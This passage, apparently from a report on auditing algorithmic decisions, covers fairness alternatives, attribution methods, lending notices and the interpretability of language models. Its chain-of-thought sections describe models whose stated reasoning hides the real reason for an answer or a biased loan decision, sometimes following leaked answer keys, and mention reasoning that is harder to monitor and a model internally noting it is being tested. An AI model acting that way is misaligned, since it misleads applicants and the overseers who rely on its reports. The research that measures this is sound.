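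A readable model also shows less when it is one of many models that perform about equally well, a group called the Rashomon set. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar performance can have significantly different curves. Two such models can also disagree about the same applicant, so whether the applicant passes depends on the developer's arbitrary choice between them.

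This variety is useful in disparate impact cases. In the test on 200 past employees, the hiring software passed 60% of men and 42% of women and was right about 138 people. Suppose the vendor retrains it without data on employment gaps, and the new model passes 58% of men and 52% of women and is still right about 138 people. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.90 with no loss of accuracy. Plaintiffs can use this kind of less discriminatory alternative to win the last step of a case.

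In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine how far such a search can go. They first show that good measurements on existing data are not enough. A rule that selects exactly the good employees in the old records and every later applicant has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but is useless. They therefore define an alternative as a model that one can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to judge what is reasonable, partly by asking whether the proposed model is much more complex than the original.

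There is also a mathematical limit. Let a model's utility be its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an equally useful model with no gap can exist only if the original's utility is at most

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would do well and badly. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, setting λ to 1 gives U* = 1 − (1,000/1,300) × 0.3 = 0.77. The system in that example had a true positive rate of 0.80 and an overall false positive rate of 140/1,300, so its utility was 0.69. This is below 0.77, so an equally useful rule with no gap is possible, although the system's impact ratio was only 0.4.

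That result refutes an employer's claim that the mathematics made the gap unavoidable, but it establishes little else. The best rule without a gap would select all 700 people who would do well, plus 300 others from group 2, and no real model can identify those 700. Laufer and colleagues warn that a reasonable model cannot achieve many of the possible combinations.

They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But a company with full information about the population could efficiently get very close to the best result, so the difficulty of the search is a weak reason not to try.

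Laufer and colleagues trained many versions of the same model on resampled data or with different random seeds. They picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested it on another. On census income data, choosing among 100 decision trees cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points with no clear loss of utility. For random forests, which average many trees, the gap fell by one point or less, and utility rose slightly. On a small German credit dataset, there was no significant improvement, and the version they picked had the smallest gap on the test data about as often as a random pick would.

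A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues doubt that courts should punish companies for this. A plaintiff who has seen the real applicants can also pick out a model that the company could not have known to prefer beforehand.

These gains are modest partly because the search kept the data and the label fixed. In the health care case described above, changing the label alone had a large effect.

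*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The starting assumption is that none exists, and it is rejected only if the data show otherwise, so a company with little data could pass easily.

### What a readable formula leaves open

The points system shows its deduction for employment gaps, but only a comparison of the applicants can show whether gaps are a proxy for sex. In the parole scorecard, arrests under local ordinances may partly reflect where police patrol, and the table of points cannot confirm or rule that out.

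A readable formula can also have a bad label. A scorecard that predicted the cost of care would repeat the hospital tool's mistake.

A readable model can still produce unequal outcomes, so Amsterdam's readable model for checking welfare applications still needed disparity tests. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make better decisions when they use a readable model.

Readers can easily mistake a coefficient for a cause. If a rejected applicant earns the professional certificate, her score will rise by 30 points, but she may not become any better at the job. The certificate may just be common among people who were already good at it. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations, and that some would change if the model were retrained with variables added or removed. A curve reliably shows how the model uses a variable, but a hospital that wants to know how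 asthma affects its patients needs a different kind of study.

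## What do explanations of an opaque model establish?

Someone who can't read a model's formula can use a separate method to estimate why the model gave a particular output. Most of these methods are feature attributions, which assign each input a number for its contribution to that output. The popular methods often give different numbers for the same decision, partly because they define contribution differently.

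A hypothetical lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 45. The model has two inputs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. "Income" is how far the applicant's income falls short of a target, and "postcode" is how often people in the area default.

Risk score = 10 × income + 20 × postcode + 20 × income × postcode

An applicant with 1 on both inputs scores 50, so the lender refuses her.

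### Four ways to explain one refusal

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one person:

1. Make many copies of her record, often thousands, with random changes.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Fit a straight-line formula to the results and report its coefficients.

If the copies stay close to our applicant, the coefficients are about 30 for income and 40 for postcode. They describe how the score varies among people very similar to her.

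A gradient is the slope of the score for a tiny change in one input. Calculating it exactly requires access to the model's internals. The slope for income is 10 + 20 × postcode = 30, and for postcode it is 20 + 20 × income = 40. When the input is an image, software can colour each pixel by its slope to make a saliency map.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline. Here the baseline is a person with 0 on both inputs:

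1. Run the model with every combination of the applicant's inputs, taking the missing ones from the baseline. The score is 0 with neither input, 10 with income alone, 20 with postcode alone and 50 with both.
2. Add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each one raises the score.
3. Average these increases for each input.

Income adds 10 if it comes first and 50 − 20 = 30 if it comes second, so it receives 20. Postcode adds 20 or 40, so it receives 30. The two shares add up to 50. For d inputs, the share of input j is

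φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are present. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so software usually samples them or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

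A related method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x:

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [slope for input j at b + α(x − b)] dα

Along this line, the slope for income rises steadily from 10 to 30 and the slope for postcode from 20 to 40. The averages are 20 and 30, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods don't always agree.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. The software tries altered records, keeps those the model would accept and picks the one closest to the original. Our applicant would pass if her postcode input were an eighth lower or her income input a sixth lower. The software would pick the postcode change because it is smaller, although she would have to move house to make it. Somebody therefore has to decide how to compare the sizes of different changes and which changes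 are realistic.

| Method | Question it answers | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score vary among very similar people? | about 30 | about 40 |
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if one input changes slightly? | 30 | 40 |
| SHAP | How much of the difference from the baseline goes to each input? | 20 | 30 |
| Counterfactual | What change would reverse the decision? | one sixth lower | or one eighth lower |

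### The baseline and correlated inputs

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with somebody who has a good income but lives in the same kind of area, a baseline of 0 for income and 1 for postcode. This person scores 20. Switching to the applicant's income raises the score by 30, and switching to her postcode changes nothing. SHAP now attributes 30 points to income and 0 to postcode. The model and the applicant are the same as before, and both results are correct for the baselines used.

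When inputs are correlated, the explanation also depends on how the software fills in a missing input. It can draw values from the whole population (the interventional version of SHAP) or only from people who share the applicant's known inputs (the conditional version). Suppose a second model ignores income and gives 50 points to everyone from a poor area and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants live in poor areas, and the same half have low incomes. The average score is 25, so an applicant from a poor area scores 25 points above average, and SHAP divides those points between the inputs. The interventional version assigns all 25 to postcode, while the conditional version assigns 12.5 each to postcode and income, because income predicts the score as well as postcode does.

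The interventional version is better for finding out what the formula uses, but it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as low incomes in rich areas, where the output may mean little. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these hidden choices and recommend that anyone who reports attributions also state the choices behind them. A reader who doesn't know those choices cannot interpret "postcode: 30".

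Removing one input at a time has the same problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of two inputs that record the same missed payment. Removing either one loses no information because the other remains, so each looks worthless even though the missed payment is informative.

### Testing whether an explanation matches the model

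The methods often disagree on real models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 inputs. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the paper's online study, people either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the disagreement, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

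Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they are designed to answer different questions. Some of the disagreement is noise, however. Because LIME uses random copies, two runs on the same person can give different explanations, and Ferrara found SHAP more stable than LIME in a fairness test built on attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that even a stable method can give the same unfaithful explanation every time.

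In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more direct check on methods for image models. They produced a saliency map from a trained network, then replaced what the network had learned with random numbers, layer by layer, and produced the map again. A method that depends on what the network learned should then give a very different map. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random.

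A second check used networks that had been trained on shuffled labels and so could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. This result was important because people had trusted such maps partly for looking sensible.

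Later work weakened the case against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reported that integrated gradients seemed to fail when researchers ignored the sign of each attribution, but passed when they kept it. Failing the check is therefore a warning sign, but doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. Passing establishes even less, because a method that turned the network's parameters into meaningless noise would also pass.

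Deletion tests check one explanation at a time. The examiner replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with neutral values and sees whether the score falls sharply. In the lender's first model, replacing postcode with 0 lowers the score from 50 to 10, and replacing income instead lowers it to 20, so an explanation that puts postcode first does well. But deletion can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it, and the score may fall only because the input is strange. To avoid this, researchers can retrain the model without the deleted inputs, but then they are testing a different model.

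### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Many people read attributions as a guide to what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this reading can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score under the baseline.
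- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes values some distance from the applicant's, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than it does farther away. Moderately large neural networks meet the last condition.

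A model with a single input shows the idea. Completeness fixes the attribution at the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 50, the attribution is 0, whether the score near the applicant's income is flat, rising or falling steeply. With more inputs, the proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. So if an examiner uses only the attribution to test for a behaviour, such as the score rising with income,

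specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which reaches this limit.

The theorem therefore means that a positive attribution does not prove that raising the input raises the score, and a zero does not prove that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result.

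The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that attributions fail on most models that people build. It is also consistent with SHAP dividing up a score difference as defined. It does not apply to linear models, and gradients remain reliable for small enough changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves.

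Experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice, at least for small neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions predicted the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which are common in research on credit scoring.

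An examiner who wants to know the effect of a change can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This holds only if the output can't change too abruptly. For a model that scores loan applications, 20,000 runs should take very little computation.

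### When the tests of faithfulness conflict

Even a direct comparison with the model does not always settle which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four inputs that scores 20 when all are present. They then apply three published tests to three explanations:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between each attribution and the fall in score when that input is removed.
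- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the two highest-ranked inputs remain.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when those two inputs are removed.

| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

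Each explanation does best on one test. The top one exactly matches the fall in score when each input is removed, yet its two highest-ranked inputs produce a score of only 1 on their own. A vendor could choose the test on which its explanations do best and report the result honestly.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight tests of explanations in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to run, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. All eight use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation, but they differ in what the explanation is taken to mean. "Postcode: 30" could mean that removing postcode would lower the score by 30, that postcode matters more than income, or that postcode belongs on a short list of reasons.

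They conclude that no single test is right for every purpose, and that the choice should depend on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes of those rules. The conclusion is convincing for the eight tests, and it means that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless its publisher says which meaning of faithfulness it measures. The framework does not cover tests that alter the model itself, such as randomization or retraining.

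### The reasons lenders must give

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to adverse action notices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons" or explain how to obtain them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives four as the maximum number of reasons. Congress expected that requiring explanations would make lenders discriminate less and let applicants learn where they fell short or spot an error.

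According to the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice is therefore less precise than a counterfactual, since a lender can cite "high use of available credit" without telling the applicant how much lower it should have been.

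The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in April 2026 it removed the effects test, the basis for disparate impact claims, from Regulation B. The duty to send notices did not change.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate the reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022):

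1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use Shapley values, with this profile as the baseline, to divide the difference in risk among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The bank's example used a very favourable reference, at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. One of the regulation's examples compares applicants with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The bank's method also allows a reference near the pass mark.

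The main reason given for a refusal can depend on which approved applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They first compared each refused applicant with a broad sample of people just above the pass mark, then with the people in that band whom the model treated as most similar. Switching the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, while replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

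The most extreme case was an applicant who had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the difference in risk, measured in log-odds.

| Factor | Broad comparison group | Most similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
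| Total difference, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The broad group also used 53% of its credit on average, but only about half of its members had a late payment. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, but they used only 27% of their credit. Both groups scored just above the pass mark, so two lenders with the same model could give this applicant different main reasons for rejecting her, and both could defend their choice. The broad comparison even counts her credit history against her, although her oldest account is more than 24 years old. This reason is accurate, because the simulated formula treats a long history as a bad sign in people who use much of their credit, but it would baffle most applicants.

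Explanations can also mislead when factors matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

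Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. In the first example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which the limit allows. Lenders whose models use dozens of factors still need a rule for choosing which to name, and Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which rule the law should favour.

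### A zero for race does not show equal outcomes

These notices are meant partly to deter discrimination. Auditors also look at attributions to see whether a model uses race. Suppose a model approves everyone from area A and nobody from area B. Of 100 white applicants, 80 live in area A, and of 100 Black applicants, 30 do. So the lender approves 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.375.

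If the auditor lists race as an input, interventional SHAP assigns it exactly 0 for all 200 people, because changing someone's race never changes this model's output. That explanation is faithful to the model, even though the outcomes are very unequal. Conditional SHAP would assign race −12.5 percentage points for a Black applicant in area B, because race carries information about where people live. Neither number measures the gap in approvals, and an auditor who did not know which version the software used could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

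Attributions can also differ when outcomes are equal. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Comparing approvals would not reveal this difference, but an explanation might. Popoola and Sheppard argue, however, that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because that would require causal assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Post-hoc explanations can also be made to mislead.

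### Explanations as hypotheses

The best defence of these methods is that they help people debug models and form hypotheses. A developer can't test every combination of hundreds of inputs, and an attribution gives them a place to start. If a saliency map highlights a watermark on an X-ray, the developer can cover the watermark and run the model again. If the lead is false, they have only run one unnecessary test, but an omission is more serious because people may not think to check an input that the explanation ranked near zero.

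Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built such checks into a system called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision, using tools such as SHAP, and then tests its draft:

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
2. Pick out the claims that rest only on unreliable tools or general knowledge.
3. For each of these, plan up to three checks that could contradict it, such as changing an input.
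4. Run the explained model on the altered inputs.
5. Keep the claims that survive, remove or rewrite those that fail, and omit or qualify the rest.

The researchers tried this on three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. If the draft said that a program made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, FAX could remove the information about iron and check whether the program still made the pickaxe. To score each finished explanation, the researchers had a language model use it to predict what the program would do in five altered situations. Across 41 questions, 46% of the predictions were right with FAX, compared with 20% for the best alternative. A version that revised its draft without testing any claims got 18%, so the improvement came from the tests.

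The scoring closely resembles FAX's own checks, which probably favours FAX, yet more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The study did not test whether people understood the programs better. FAX also processed about 2.6 times as much text as the same system without the checks.

On three standard tabular datasets, including COMPAS, the checks made little difference. FAX scored 0.70 and the version without checks scored 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A language model that used no explanation tools scored highest, at 0.74, probably because it had learned what usually predicts diabetes, loan default or reoffending. An explanation can therefore seem accurate because it fits what is generally true of borrowers, even if it contains nothing specific to the lender's model.

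## Can a language model's stated reasons or internal features explain its decisions?

An employer that screens CVs with a language model can ask the model to write an explanation of its decision, without using LIME or SHAP. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

A language model writes its reasoning one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it, so reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer. If the model writes "she has only one year of experience", that sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows. But each word also depends on a large calculation inside the model's layers, which the reader doesn't see. The text need not mention everything that influenced the decision, so it is only partial evidence of how the model reached it.

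Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that the effect on the answers varied substantially by task, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. A model usually needs the written steps for a long calculation but probably not for a yes/no decision about a CV, so its stated reasons for the CV decision could more easily sound right without being the real ones.

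The newest models make this problem worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities tend to increase with the changes developers make to improve their models, so OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor, though it calls its measures of these abilities imperfect. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

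### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

The standard experiment needs only black-box access:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

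The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 whose reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Cues such as a suggested answer changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention the cues. In a test of social bias, the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two newer models with six kinds of cue. The faithfulness rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning was longer when it left out the cue.

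Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written cue. To check the reasoning, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the answer depended on the cue. A separate procedure searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Rate according to Claude | Rate according to phrase search and panel |
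|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most in cases involving the professor's opinion. A text that mentions this opinion and then gives other reasons for the answer passes the phrase search, but a judge may conclude that it hides the real reason.

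With Claude as the judge, faithfulness rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relationship to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model, so a vendor's figure is of very little use unless the vendor also specifies the cues and the judge.

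Using a rough keyword search, Young also found that the reasoning mentioned the cue about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A rejected applicant who gets any explanation will probably get the final answer, not the reasoning.

Some of the omissions may not be misleading. Adding almost any text to a prompt can change an uncertain answer, and Young ran each question only once without a cue, so chance probably explains some of the switches. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair if the text truthfully gives the other reasons for an answer, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know the omitted reason.

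A careful reader can catch some unfaithful reasoning. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that many unfaithful chains of thought are inconsistent and change direction abruptly near the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without planted cues. One sign of it is that a model answers yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time.

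### Reasons for hiring and lending that omit race and sex

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are very different tasks from exam questions with leaked answers. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed characteristics that might affect a decision. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without, and compared the decisions using McNemar's test with Bonferroni's correction. The method reports a hidden bias if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model's stated reasoning cites the characteristic in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

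All seven models had hidden biases. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants, the same directions Karvonen and Marks had found in hiring. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. In loan decisions, some models also favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, biases that few auditors would have thought to test for.

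Two loan applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one, giving the applicant's debt relative to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 points, but the reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Each explanation looks sensible on its own, so someone who reads a single file cannot tell that religion affected the decision.

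A model that openly mentions a characteristic may still be influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes called such details irrelevant. The method drops characteristics that the model often cites in its reasoning, so a model with few hidden biases may still have many that involve characteristics it mentions.

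To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases, either openly or in secret. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. Its weak point is the paired applications, which a language model writes. A quality check rejected 42% of the proposed characteristics, mostly to avoid pairs that differed in more than one respect. Some flawed pairs probably still got through.

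*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that, in most cases, bias in the reasoning correlated with bias in the answers at less than 0.6. If a model's reasoning cites an applicant's sex, that is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of any mention is weak evidence that sex played no part in the decision. A paired test is a much better way to check.

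### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The simplest tool for examining a model's internal activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations v to predict some property, such as the applicant's sex:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · v + b)))

Training chooses the probe's weights w and constant b. If the probe correctly predicts the sex of 95% of new applicants, the activations contain information about sex, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses that information.

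A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into features without being told what they are. It is a second network, which turns each activation into a much longer list of features f and then rebuilds the activation from them as v̂. In the basic version, training minimises

|v − v̂|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The features can't be negative, and the penalty λ keeps most of them at zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "women's colleges". The label is also based on correlation and can be wrong.

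Causal evidence requires an intervention, in which the auditor changes one feature, leaves everything else alone and reruns the rest of the model. Suppose a model selects 60% of men and 50% of women, and with the "women's colleges" feature switched off it selects 60% and 57%. The feature accounts for most of the gap on these applications. If the selection rates had not changed, the auditor could conclude less, because the model might have the same information in another feature. A large change to a feature can also push the model into a state that no real CV would produce. Karvonen and Marks' edit, which nearly closed the gaps in hiring, is causal evidence of this kind.

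Even so, all of these methods can produce convincing but meaningless explanations. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish because it had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper reports that attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. As with saliency maps, an auditor should run the same analysis on an untrained network and compare the results.

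A newer tool turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this in its output. They can also reveal a user's gender when the model can infer it from context. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

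### Can an auditor read individual neurons?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on interpreting neurons, the units that make up a network. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features.

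In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits behind these figures preliminary. The exact share depends on what counts as one job.

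The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence for a different model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one class of neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text, so the accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

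*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off, so part of the evidence is causal.

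*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. If this finding holds up, an auditor could examine a model directly, without first training a second network that might miss something. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples (probes), so an auditor who has labelled examples should probably still use a probe.

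Interpreting individual neurons is still far from explaining a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word or part of a word if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron were correctly labelled, nobody could explain a decision by reading 286,000 labels. A single hiring decision may depend on far fewer neurons, but showing this would require switching them off and checking whether the decision changes. No outside group has yet tested the 90% estimate, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

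### Planting a fault to test the auditors

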